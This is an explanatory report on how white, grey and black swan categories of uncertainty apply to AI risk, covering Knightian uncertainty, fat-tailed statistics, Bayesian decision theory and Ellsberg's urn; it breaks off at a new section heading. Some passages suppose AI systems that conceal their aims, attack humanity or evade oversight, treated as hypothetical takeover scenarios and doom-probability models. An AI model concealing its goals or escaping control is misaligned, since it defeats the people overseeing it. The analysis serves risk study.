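# White, Grey and Black Swans in AI Risk: Three Kinds of Uncertainty and How Each Can Be Managed

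## What white, grey and black swans are

White, grey and black swans are names for events, sorted by how much people knew about them beforehand. A white swan is familiar, and frequent enough to count. A grey swan is foreseeable, but too rare or too variable in size to be given reliable odds. A black swan is a kind of event that the people concerned had not thought of until it happened. The terms are used mostly in finance and insurance. Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted them because an AI system can cause thousands of small mistakes that its owner can count, disasters that experts fear but cannot reliably estimate the odds of, and perhaps harms that nobody has thought of. People who use the terms disagree about whether the colours mark real divisions, and therefore about whether each colour needs its own methods.

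### Origin of the term

The Roman satirist Juvenal called a good wife a rare bird, very like a black swan, joking that no such creature existed. *A rare bird* (David Haworth, The Conversation, 2021) traces the phrase into several European languages, where it meant something unbelievable, like flying pigs in English. In 1636 Antonie Caen, on a Dutch ship off western Australia, noted black birds "as large as swans". In 1697 Willem de Vlamingh's Dutch expedition saw many black swans on what is now the Swan River in Perth.

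Australian Geographic's *Black swan* recounts that the philosopher John Stuart Mill used "all swans are white" in 1843 as an example of how many consistent observations can encourage a wrong conclusion. The philosopher Karl Popper used the same statement in 1959 to distinguish proof from refutation. Nobody can prove it, because nobody can inspect every swan, but one black swan disproves it.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, turned this point about logic into a claim about history and money. He published a short definition of a black swan in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, which appeared on the website Edge in 2004, and the full version in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In the book's prologue, Taleb gives a black swan three features. It is rare, meaning that it lies outside regular expectations and nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility. It has an extreme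 impact. And people explain it afterwards, which makes it look predictable although nobody predicted it. His examples include the First World War, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet, so a black swan can be welcome as well as ruinous.

In notes to the second edition's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds* (2010), Taleb tried to prevent two misreadings. He was asking how much of history exceptional events account for and how to be robust to the bad ones, not whether an exception is possible, which was the philosophers' problem. He also denied that any event is a black swan for everybody. For example, the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

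### Probability, event space, expected loss and the tail

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers a million questions a day. Reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 answers and find that 200 are wrong.

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely an outcome is. When the same situation recurs often enough, people can estimate the probability by counting. Here the count is 200 wrong answers out of 10,000, or 2%, and with a sample that large, the true rate very probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%. Expected loss is probability times cost, so if a wrong answer costs the company one dollar on average in refunds and staff time, each answer carries an expected loss of two cents. At a million answers a day, that comes to 20,000 dollars a day. The error rate is a white swan because the company can estimate it this way and budget for the loss,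 as long as the assistant and its users stay much the same.

Before anyone can assign probabilities, somebody has to list what can happen. This list is called the event space. For an answer that is either right or wrong, it has two entries, and their probabilities add up to 1. Leidner (2015), in *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks*, uses the example of a coin toss. The usual list is heads and tails, but a more complete one includes the coin landing on its side. If that entry is left out, the outcome has no probability at all, rather than a probability of zero, and later calculations cannot bring it in. Observation may not fix the omission either. Leidner imagines a list that grows as results come in, and after nearly a million tosses it still contains only heads and tails.

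Losses also differ in size. A probability distribution gives the likelihood of each size, and most of the assistant's mistakes lose a few cents or a few dollars. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where losses are very large and very unlikely. A tail can be thin, so that extreme losses hardly affect the total, or fat, so that a single extreme loss can exceed all the others combined.

Now suppose that criminals use the assistant to run a major cyberattack that shuts down a chain of hospitals. The company's security team has this on its list. An academic at Queensland University of Technology, writing in Stuff in November 2025, likewise put AI-assisted cyberattacks among AI's grey swans, meaning shocks that people see coming and do not prepare for. But the team has no dependable estimate of how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. If it guesses that the damage would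 be 2 billion dollars, the expected loss is 2 million dollars a year if the annual chance of an attack is one in a thousand, and 100 million if it is one in twenty. Five years without an attack would barely help the team choose between these two probabilities, because the chance of five quiet years is 99.5% under the lower one and 77% under the higher one.

The company's black swan is a harm from the assistant that nobody there has listed. The company can't give a current example, because naming the harm would add it to the list. Leidner describes a risk by its type, likelihood and impact. The company can specify all three for wrong answers. For the cyberattack, it can specify the type but only guess at the likelihood and impact. It can't specify even the type of an unlisted harm, so it has no likelihood and impact to multiply.

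### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Economists drew part of this distinction long before Taleb. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight of the University of Chicago reserved "risk" for chances people can measure and "uncertainty" for chances they cannot. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT whom Kutler quotes in *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* (2021), gives roulette, blackjack and lotteries as examples of Knightian risk. His examples of Knightian uncertainty are discovering intelligent life outside the solar system and surviving a nuclear war with Russia.

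People can at least name alien life and nuclear war, but in other cases they cannot even name the possible events. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, observe that Knight never states whether the possible events are known under uncertainty, though he implies that they are. They therefore divide unmeasurable cases into those where only the probabilities are unknown and those where the possible events are unknown too. The economist John Kay describes the same extreme in *Coronavirus* (2020), where he places "unknown unknowns" at the opposite pole from true randomness and identifies Taleb's black swan with them.

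So the three swans line up with three states of knowledge:

- White swans go with risk. The outcomes are on the list, and records supply their odds.
- Grey swans go with Knightian uncertainty. The outcomes are on the list and the odds are missing, or too rough to lean on.
- Black swans go with unawareness, which means that the list itself is short of at least one outcome.

The popular terms for knowns and unknowns roughly match the three kinds of swan, but writers use them differently. Barth and Schreft call white swans "known knowns", grey swans "known unknowns" and black swans "unknown unknowns". The Econbrowser guest post *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019) uses "known unknowns" for risks with a known distribution, which Barth and Schreft would call known knowns. Lo uses "unknown unknowns" for new technologies whose randomness nobody can quantify, including ones that people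 can easily imagine. The meaning of "Knightian uncertainty" also varies, and Barth and Schreft use it for both grey and black swans.

### Rival uses of the colours

Of the three terms, "white swan" varies most in meaning. Aon's *Respecting the Grey Swan* (2021), a study written by Deborah Pretty of Pentland Analytics for the insurance broker, uses it for ordinary losses, which happen with reasonable frequency, do reasonable damage and leave plenty of data. Taleb means something close to the opposite of ordinary. In a 2010 interview that Leidner quotes, his white swan is a bridge too weak for the heavy trucks already on their way to it, so that the collapse is "only a matter of time". An observer who can see the trucks can foresee the collapse without any record of earlier ones. Nouriel Roubini's usage is closer to Taleb's. His *Revisiting the White Swans of 2020* (2020) applies the term to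 foreseeable crises that could set off a global disturbance.

Barth and Schreft define a white swan differently again, as an event that is well understood but infrequent and has a large impact. They call anything with a smaller impact a duck, so the AI assistant's everyday errors would be ducks. In their scheme, a kind of event can also change colour over time. The first financial crisis was a black swan, and it made later ones grey. A grey swan turns white if it recurs often enough for people to understand it.

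Taleb's first criterion for a black swan conflates being rare with being unthought-of. Barth and Schreft argue that the two are incompatible, because calling something a once-in-a-century event requires a distribution with that event in its tail, so someone must already have thought of it. Aon's report likewise places grey swans in the tails of the distribution and black swans outside it. Some writers on AI use the term more loosely, calling any rare catastrophe a black swan, including catastrophes that researchers have discussed for years. Taleb has complained about such loose use. In *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan*, a 2020 article in The New Yorker, he said he had not meant the term as "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". He considered the pandemic a white swan because he and others had warned of it.

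Barth and Schreft, like Aon, define black swans as unknown unknowns, but the two sources classify every event in this table differently.

| Event | Barth and Schreft | Aon | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash, 1987 | Grey | Black | Black (Taleb) |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Black | Grey | Black for the victims (Taleb); black (Econbrowser, Stuff) |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Black | Grey | |
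| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | White | Grey | |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Black | Grey | White (Taleb); grey (Stuff) |

The two classifications rest on different evidence. Aon's report classifies an event as grey if there were warnings that it might happen. Before September 11, Islamist militants had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, hijackers had meant to crash an airliner into the Eiffel Tower in 1994, and the authorities had foiled a plot to blow up eleven airliners over the Pacific in 1995. Before COVID-19, there had been SARS, MERS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza, and the World Health Organization had said in 2019 that the world was not prepared. Barth and Schreft classify an event as black if it overturned the common understanding of how the world works. It can be black even if a few people had contemplated it, provided that its meaning was so poorly understood that it changed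 the general view of what is possible.

That proviso makes their category wider than their phrase "unknown unknown" suggests. This is reasonable for regulators, who have to cope with shocks that the market as a whole has misjudged. It is less useful for asking whether anyone could have listed an AI harm in advance, because a harm that several people had already listed could still count as a black swan.

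### The definitions from here on

In this report, a white swan is a known kind of event that happens often enough for people to estimate its rate from records. A grey swan is a known kind of event that is too rare, or too variable in size, for records to give a reliable estimate of its probability or harm. A black swan is a high-impact event of a kind that the decision-makers had not thought of beforehand.

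These definitions are closest to Aon's for white and grey swans, and follow Taleb in making black swans depend on the observer. COVID-19 is grey under them, because health authorities had listed pandemics as a risk but could not say when the next would come or how bad it would be. The classification of September 11 depends on whose list of risks is used and how specific its entries are. Many lists included a large attack by al-Qaeda, but few included the use of hijacked airliners as weapons against buildings. Taleb's doomed bridge doesn't fit any of the three categories well, because the near-certainty of its collapse comes from seeing the trucks rather than from a record of past collapses.

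### Three kinds, or one scale?

Taleb's own words support both the view that grey and black swans differ in degree and the view that they differ in kind. The glossary to his 2007 book defines grey swans as black swans "that we can somewhat take into account", such as earthquakes and stock market crashes, and "somewhat" suggests a difference of degree. Elsewhere in the book, in a line that Kutler quotes, grey swans are extremes that one can model and black swans are unknown unknowns, which sounds like a difference in kind.

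Writers disagree about whether the categories have sharp boundaries. Barth and Schreft want a hard boundary around the unknown unknowns, because they think better prediction helps with everything else. Michael Mainelli of the consultancy Z/Yen told Kutler that once people think in terms of a distribution, the animal names just describe parts of it, some near the middle and some far down the tail. The Queensland academic in Stuff writes of "a spectrum of predictability".

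The dispute is about whether an outcome nobody has thought of is an extreme case of not knowing the odds or a different kind of ignorance. The answer affects how the company with the AI assistant should handle a harm missing from its security team's list. If the colours are regions of one scale, the unlisted harm differs from a cyberattack only in being more uncertain, and the team can handle it with wider margins and more cautious estimates. If the colours are different kinds of thing, no margin around a listed risk covers the unlisted harm, and the team needs another method.

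## The view that the three differ in kind

The case for a difference in kind is that the mathematics that works for white swans gives bad answers about grey ones, and that no mathematics of probability gets started on black ones. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. When losses are thin-tailed and come from many independent cases, the average in the records settles quickly, so past losses are a good guide to future ones.
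2. When losses are fat-tailed, that average may settle too slowly to be of use, or never settle, so estimates need a different kind of statistics.
3. When nobody has described an outcome, it has no probability, so there is nothing for any statistics to estimate.
4. Therefore each colour needs its own mathematics, and a method that manages one of them gives no assurance about the others.

### White swans: averages that settle

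The company with the AI assistant expects to lose 20,000 dollars a day, because the assistant gives a million answers, 2% of them are wrong, and each error costs a dollar. Suppose each answer is right or wrong independently. The standard deviation of the daily bill, which measures how far it typically strays from its average, is then the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 140 dollars. On about 95 days in 100, the bill will fall within 280 dollars of 20,000, because the random variation in independent errors mostly cancels out. The typical gap between a sample's average and the true average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as much data halves it.

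This works because no single case matters much. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, calls settings like this Mediocristan and their opposite Extremistan. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes their total weight, whereas adding Bill Gates multiplies their total wealth by more than 100,000.

Thin tails also make a very bad total more likely to come from several bad results than from one extreme result. Under a normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution that heights roughly follow, a result more than 3 standard deviations above the average has a probability of 0.00135, and one more than 6 above it has a probability of about one in a billion. Two independent results above 3 are therefore about 1,850 times as likely as one above 6. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives the example of two people picked at random whose heights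 add up to 4.1 metres. Most likely each is 2.05 metres tall. If their combined wealth is 36 million dollars, most likely one of them has nearly all of it. An insurer can pool losses that behave like heights, because only a long run of bad luck would ruin it, but a single claim can ruin it if losses behave like wealth.

Premise 1 is a theorem, so the only doubt is whether its conditions hold in a given case. For AI, the condition in doubt is independence, because millions of users share one model. If errors share a cause, counting a great many of them isn't enough to make the next day's bill predictable. Suppose the day's questions come in 100 batches of 10,000 near-identical ones, and the assistant gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. The error rate is still 2% and the expected bill is still 20,000 dollars, but the standard deviation rises from 140 dollars to 14,000, and on about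 13% of days there are no errors at all. Taleb makes a related point about early comparisons between COVID-19 and drowning in swimming pools. The two risks may have been similar for one person, but a neighbour's infection raises your own chance of infection, which isn't true of drowning.

### Grey swans and the tail exponent

Many fat-tailed quantities roughly follow a power law. Beyond some size, the probability of a loss larger than x is

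P(loss > x) = C / x^α

where C is a constant and α, the tail exponent, sets how fast large losses thin out. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. At an exponent of 1.5, doubling the size of a loss makes it 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times rarer, and this is as true between 1 billion and 2 billion dollars as between 1 million and 2 million. Under a normal curve, going from 3 standard deviations to 6 makes a result about 1.4 million times rarer. Going from 6 to 12 makes it rarer by a factor with 24 digits.

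Whether a power law has a finite average depends on its exponent, α. We can see why by sorting losses into bands that double in size, such as 1 to 2 million dollars, 2 to 4 million, and so on without end. Each step up doubles the size of the losses and divides their frequency by 2^α. If α is 1.5, each band adds 2/2.8, or about 0.7, times as much to the average as the band below it, so the contributions shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If α is 1, each band adds as much as the one below it, so the sum grows without limit and the average is infinite.

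The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, depends on squared sizes. Doubling a loss multiplies its square by four, so the variance is infinite at any exponent of 2 or less. A loss distribution with an exponent of 1.5 has a finite average but an infinite variance. Every finite sample still has a finite variance, but it varies from sample to sample. As a sample grows, its variance drifts, looks settled for a while and then jumps when the next extreme loss arrives.

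Taleb calculates how much data it takes to estimate an average in such cases. He starts with the precision that 30 observations give under a normal curve, then works out how many observations other stable distributions with the same scale need to match it. These distributions have power-law tails and keep their shape when independent draws are added together.

| Tail exponent | Doubling a large loss makes it rarer by | Observations needed, symmetric | Observations needed, one-tailed |
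|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | No fixed factor | 30 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 times | 75 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 567 | 737 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 times | 574,634 | 1.88 million |
| 1.125 | 2.2 times | 6 trillion | 186 trillion |
| 1 | 2 times | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The number of observations required is extremely sensitive to the exponent. In the symmetric case, lowering the exponent from 1.25 to 1.125 multiplies that number by about ten million. The "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land, has an exponent of roughly 1.13 or 1.14. The book says this pattern requires 100 billion observations in one chapter and more than a billion in another. There will never be enough AI catastrophes to calculate an average from either number of observations.

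Some of the published comparisons are too pessimistic, though. At an exponent of 3 the variance is finite, yet *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), in which Taleb introduced the method, says that a one-tailed power law still needs 543 observations to match 30 normal ones. That figure comes from a shortcut formula. Calculating directly from the underlying definition, which equates the average error of the two sample means, gives about 60 observations, and needing twice the data is hardly a difference in kind.

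These figures also assume that the analyst averages the records directly. It is better to estimate the tail exponent first and calculate the average from that, as Taleb recommends, because this accounts for extremes that happen to be missing from the records. For deaths in wars, this method gives an average between 3.3 and 3.8 times the average in the records. So grey swans do need different statistics, as premise 2 states, but they can still be analysed statistically.

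The better method still depends on an accurate estimate of the exponent. In the simplest power law, the average loss is the smallest loss multiplied by α/(α − 1), where α is the exponent. The average is therefore 3 times the smallest loss at an exponent of 1.5, 5 times at 1.25 and 11 times at 1.1. Taleb's 2008 essay reports more than 40,000 estimates of the exponent from economic data, with an average error greater than 1. He adds that a smaller error can multiply the expected loss beyond a given threshold by more than ten.

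An analyst first has to know whether the losses have thin or fat tails. One extreme event can rule out thin tails, but no number of quiet years can establish them, because a fat-tailed process also has long quiet stretches. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the cause a "10 sigma" event, meaning 10 standard deviations. The probability of such an event is about one in 130 billion trillion under a normal curve. Taleb calculates that it is one in 203 under a power law with an exponent of 2. If those are the only two candidates, even someone who began 99.9999% sure of the normal curve should abandon it after one such event.

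### The four quadrants

How much a fat tail matters also depends on the payoff. Taleb's 2008 essay sorts decisions by whether the tail is thin or fat and whether the payoff is simple or complex. A simple payoff, such as a bet on a football match, depends only on whether something happens, while a complex payoff also depends on how large the event is.

| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple payoff** | First quadrant: statistics "does wonders" | Second quadrant: a well-studied problem, but few real decisions are this simple |
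| **Complex payoff** | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: do not base decisions on statistical claims |

The company's real decision about the cyberattack that uses the assistant to shut down a chain of hospitals is how much money to hold against the damage. That decision belongs in the fourth quadrant, whereas a bet on whether the attack happens this year belongs in the second.

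Taleb gives several reasons why statistics fails there. People observe events, not the distribution that produced them, and many distributions can fit the same record but give different probabilities for events outside it. The rarer the event, the more its estimated probability depends on the analyst's theory. Estimating the frequency of rarer events also requires longer records. In his illustration, it takes perhaps 3,000 days of records for an event that happens every 1,000 days, and 15,000 days or more for one that happens every 5,000. If the most harmful events are also the rarest, their probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

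You can correctly forecast that the event will occur and still know little about how much harm it will do. If you know only that a person is older than 100, a guess of about 102.5 will be close. But according to Taleb, a war that has killed more than 5 million people should kill about 10 million, and one that has killed more than 500 million would kill a billion or more. However high the threshold is, the expected total is well above it. The company's security team could therefore be right that an attack is coming and still badly misjudge the damage.

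Textbook statistics, which relies on sample averages and standard deviations, fails in the fourth quadrant, but some other statistical methods still work there. The estimate of war deaths in the 2020 book, for example, is a fourth-quadrant calculation, with a fat tail and a payoff measured in lives.

The map is also weaker support for three separate kinds than it looks, because it separates white swans from the rest but has no line between grey and black. Taleb calls the fourth quadrant "the Black Swan domain", but the wars and market crashes in it are known kinds of event, so most of them are grey swans as this report defines the term. He also says that he groups cases of "I don't know" with the fat-tailed ones for the sake of decision-making, which is sensible for someone who has to act.

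### Black swans: outcomes nobody has described

Premise 3 depends on the event space. A probability measure is a rule that assigns a number to each set of listed outcomes, so it assigns no number to an outcome that is not on the list.

Failing to think of a harm is different from lacking data about it. A company with no records of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals still knows what such a record would look like, so it can wait for one, ask other firms, run tests, or ask experts for a range of guesses. It can't do this for a harm nobody has thought of, because it doesn't know what to ask about.

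Kay's 2016 Irish Times column, *The enduring certainty of radical uncertainty*, illustrates the point with the smartphone. If someone had described a smartphone to the economist Milton Friedman in 1976, he would not have understood the description, let alone been able to estimate the probability that anyone would invent or buy one. Kay writes that a reader who asked him which black swans were most likely to appear in the next five years "could not have missed the point more comprehensively".

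Kay developed the idea in *Radical Uncertainty*, a book he wrote with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. They distinguish uncertainty that people can resolve, by looking something up or by using a known distribution as in roulette, from "radical uncertainty", which people can't resolve in either way. They call COVID-19 a classic example, because people knew that pandemics were likely but didn't know enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. They describe giving a probability anyway as "spurious precision".

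Radical uncertainty is therefore wider than unawareness. SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty* (2023), a policy brief by Kay for a European finance forum, denies that the pandemic was a black swan, which it describes as something nobody could have imagined beforehand, like the wheel before its invention. It also denies that the pandemic was a long-tail result from a known distribution, like a fair coin landing heads twenty times in a row. King and Kay's main division is thus between known odds and everything else, which puts grey and black swans in the same category. They agree that there are differences in kind, but they draw the most important one in a different place from premise 3.

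Santoli and Siebenbrunner, two mathematicians at Oxford, give a sharper reason for separating grey from black in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018). They point out that people can still make decisions under Knightian uncertainty, where the outcomes are known but the odds are not. One method is maximin, which means choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the listed harms could cost the company at most $2 billion if the assistant has access to customers' accounts, and at most $500 million if it does not. Under maximin, the company would withhold access, and it would not need probabilities to decide. But the comparison includes only listed harms, and an unlisted one could make either plan the worse one. A grey swan therefore rules out some methods of calculation, while a black swan is left out of all of them because it is not on the list.

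The paper also tries to prove that such events must occur. It defines a black swan as an event that a given observer cannot imagine, and it makes two assumptions:

- Some event occurs that is so bad that the observer cannot imagine anything worse.
- For every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs.

By the second assumption, something worse than the event in the first assumption occurs, and by the first, the observer cannot imagine it. The proof is valid, but both assumptions are doubtful. The second requires an endless series of ever worse events, all of which occur. It is false if only finitely many things ever happen or if there is a worst possible event, and human extinction is a plausible candidate for that.

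The first assumption links whether people can imagine an outcome to how bad it would be. The paper supports this with Turing's result on the halting problem, that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running, but Santoli and Siebenbrunner concede that the result does not fully extend to their assumption. People also imagine the end of the world quite easily, but they tend to miss the particular mechanism, which may be small and odd. So Turing's result gives little reason to expect black swans, and history is better evidence that they occur. The point about maximin doesn't depend on Turing's result.

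### The argument applied to AI

Estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity show how the contents of a list can drive a number. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with four ways for humanity to survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
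- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable AI that has the goal of doing so.

Doom requires all four to fail. Someone with no idea how likely any of them is to fail might give each a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of doom is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

Grossi first changes the number without adding evidence. Some ways of overseeing AI would use AI and would work only if that AI had safe goals, so they fail if the third barrier fails. Counting them as half of all oversight methods raises the last barrier's chance of failure from 50% to 75%, and the chance of doom to 9.4%. A similar adjustment for methods that depend on a research ban then raises the chance of doom to 10.4%.

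Grossi then considers ways of surviving that nobody has listed. One remedy is to add a single catch-all entry for them. If that entry has a 50% chance of failure, it halves the original chance of doom to 3.125%. If it instead stands for four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance of failure, the figure falls to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a number or even a range, because nobody knows how many entries it stands for or how they would interact with the listed ones. He thinks the same is probably true of the chance of doom, since it depends on the catch-all.

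He calls this state-space uncertainty, and adds a second kind, option uncertainty, about what an action will lead to. For example, an attempt to ban research might fail and leave people with outdated methods for controlling the AI that arrives anyway. On this view, a single percentage for doom mixes some risk with a good deal of uncertainty, without showing how much of each there is.

The calculations show that such a percentage can change a lot without any new information about the world. But the conclusion that no range is possible goes too far, because in this model an unlisted way of surviving can only lower the chance of doom. If the original four probabilities were right, 6.25% would remain an upper limit whatever the catch-all contained. Those probabilities are the weak part, since they come from treating ignorance as a 50% chance, a principle Grossi calls controversial. He also only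 partly supports the view that uncertainty differs in kind, since he thinks uncertainty is clearly a kind of risk.

Human extinction through AI is a listed outcome, so it is a grey swan, but the list may not include the routes to it. This is why detailed scenarios can mislead. In one familiar story, a single superintelligent system gains a decisive advantage over everyone, conceals its aims and then attacks. Each added detail makes such a story more vivid but less probable, because the whole story can't be more likely than any of its parts. If a story has ten details, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the full story has a chance of about 11%. Planners who prepare only for that story are unprepared for most of the ways events could go.

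But this is ordinary probability and applies to any list of known events, so it is not evidence for a third kind of swan. A different worry about scenarios does bear on premise 3. Terms such as "artificial general intelligence" cover many possible systems with different strengths and weaknesses, even though they sound like the name of one future machine, and nobody can yet describe most of these systems. If the first one built resembles none of the scenarios, its failures may not be on anyone's list. Scenarios are still one of the few ways to make the list longer, but it is a mistake to assume that they cover every possible failure.

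### Which of the differences is one of kind

The argument is weakest for white and grey swans. The main mathematical difference between them is the tail exponent, which can take any value, so they seem to differ in degree. Taleb maintains that there is still a sharp border between thin and fat tails. With fat tails, when x is very large, the chance that two independent losses add up to more than x is almost exactly twice the chance that a given one of them exceeds x alone. A huge total is therefore nearly always due to a single loss.

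The definition is exact, but it describes what happens as x grows without limit, and the division is less clear at realistic sizes. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve, counts as fat-tailed under the definition. Taleb nevertheless calls it "neither thin nor fat tailed", because it behaves like a normal curve when its variance is low and like a very fat-tailed distribution when its variance is high. His measure of fat-tailedness, kappa, runs from 0 for the normal curve to 1 for the most extreme cases among ordinary single-peaked distributions. For a one-tailed power law, kappa (calculated for the step from one observation to two) falls gradually from 0.65 at an exponent of 1.75 to 0.59 at 2 and 0.55 at 2.25, even though the variance is infinite below 2 and finite above it.

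The practical difference between white and grey swans is large enough to justify different tools, but it develops gradually. A defender of the border can reply that temperature is continuous too, yet ice is still different from water, and an infinite average is indeed a different thing from a large one. But a company cannot lose more than everything it has, so its average loss is never infinite, and with only a few years of records it cannot tell an exponent of 1.9 from one of 2.1.

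Fattening the tail of a listed loss makes extreme versions of that loss more likely, but it cannot add a harm that nobody listed, so a missing outcome is not the far end of that scale. Taleb says of black swans that "it is not about fat tails"; fat tails just make them worse. He uses the term more loosely in the same passage, where he says a large deviation can be a grey swan to someone who uses a power law and a black swan to a statistician who knows only thin tails. That statistician has listed the outcome but given it the wrong distribution, and a better distribution would fix the mistake.

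The argument therefore establishes one difference in kind, between listed and unlisted outcomes, and a scale of difficulty among the listed ones. Even that difference depends on how specific the list's entries are. The company could add "some serious harm from the assistant" to its list, leaving hardly anything unlisted. That entry would be too broad for the security team to know what to test for or whom to warn. But it is a describable outcome, and those who think the colours differ only in degree say it can have a probability like any other.

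## The view that they differ only in degree

People who think the colours are regions of one scale usually treat a probability as somebody's degree of confidence in a claim, which need not come from counting past cases. This approach is called Bayesian, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem shows how to revise such probabilities when evidence arrives. A Bayesian at the company with the AI assistant might be 2% confident that the next answer is wrong, 1% confident that criminals will use the assistant against a chain of hospitals this year, and 3% confident that it will cause some serious harm nobody has listed. The first number has far more evidence behind it than the third, but all three can go into the same calculation of expected loss.

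### Every choice implies a probability

Suppose a company can pay $1 million for a safeguard that is certain to prevent a $1 billion loss this year. The company is risk-neutral, meaning that it judges options only by the money they bring or cost on average. If the probability of the loss is p, going without the safeguard costs p × $1 billion on average, which is more than $1 million when p is above 0.1%. So the company is treating the loss as at least 0.1% likely if it buys the safeguard, and at most 0.1% likely if it declines. Its choices at other prices narrow the range. If it would pay $3 million but not $4 million, it is acting as if p is between 0.3% and 0.4%.

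She can say that nobody could calculate the odds of such a loss, but she still has to buy the safeguard or go without it. LessWrong's *Black Swans*, an entry on a web forum about reasoning and AI, concludes that deciding by how plausible a black swan seems is "still equivalent to assigning probabilities". (The entry uses the term loosely, for any high-impact event that is hard to predict or that a model leaves out.) In *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, adds that people can refuse a bet from a stranger but not the bets that circumstances impose, because doing nothing has consequences too. On this view, a manager who declines to state a probability still relies on one, which colleagues cannot challenge.

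Inferring a probability from a purchase requires several assumptions, though. If the safeguard works only half the time, buying it implies a probability of at least 0.2%. If the buyer considers one loss of $1 billion twice as bad as a thousand losses of $1 million, the minimum falls to 0.05%. An outsider therefore can't work out what she believes without knowing how she values the loss.

The inference is weaker still for a harm she has never thought of. She spends nothing on preventing it, just as she would if she thought it impossible. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), a philosophical study of decisions by people who have overlooked possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson say that a better-informed observer could describe her as implicitly giving the harm a probability of zero. But they point out that this is the observer's perspective and plays no part in her own reasoning.

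### Bets that guarantee a loss

Bayesians also need a reason why degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. The best-known reason is that a person whose confidence breaks those laws will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. This argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

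In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is 51% confident that a claim is true and 51% confident that it is false. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and the same for one that returns a dollar if it is false. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.02. Exactly one bet pays out, so she loses 2 cents either way. If she were 49% confident in each, she would sell the bookmaker both bets for 98 cents and then have to pay out a dollar.

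The argument applies to unlisted harms. Suppose the company's security team estimates how likely each harm on its list is to cause the next serious loss, and the probabilities add up to 100%. To be coherent, the team must then give unlisted causes a probability of zero, and should be willing to give away a bet that pays a million dollars if the next serious loss comes from one. Most teams would refuse because they think an unlisted cause is possible. They need to lower the probabilities of the listed harms to account for it.

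But coherence limits only how probabilities fit together. A team that gives the hospital attack a 0.1% chance of happening and a 99.9% chance of not happening is as safe from the bookmaker as one that says 5% and 95%.

The argument also assumes that a person has one price at which she will both buy and sell a bet. Suppose instead that, whether a bet is for or against the event, she pays at most 40 cents for one that returns a dollar and sells one for no less than 60 cents. The bookmaker can sell her both sides for at most 80 cents, and one of them will pay her a dollar. To buy both sides from her, he must pay at least $1.20, and he can collect only a dollar. So he can't guarantee himself a profit, even though she has no single probability for the event. Soares's point that inaction is also a choice doesn't show that she needs one. She does choose to keep what she has at any price between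 40 and 60 cents, and each of her choices fits some probability, but it doesn't follow that the same probability fits them all.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people's choices fit no single probability. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

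| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Preferring A to B makes sense only if black is less likely than red. Bets C and D both win on yellow, so preferring D to C makes sense only if black is more likely than red. No probability for black satisfies both conditions. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, because every bet ends in $100 or nothing.

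One Bayesian reply is that these people have made a mistake, and the statistician Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to show it. Anyone who dislikes bet B can toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow. If the urn holds b black balls, the chance of winning is ½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90, which is 1/3 for every value of b. This is the same chance as in bet A, so there was no reason to avoid the unknown colours.

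Soares gives a more sympathetic explanation of why people are suspicious of the urn. Outside philosophy, someone who offers a strange bet often knows something the other side doesn't, so refusing is a good habit. This explanation is fair, but it also means that the suspicion is sometimes rational. A company whose attackers know its weaknesses better than it does has good reason to be similarly wary.

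### Choosing by the worst plausible probability

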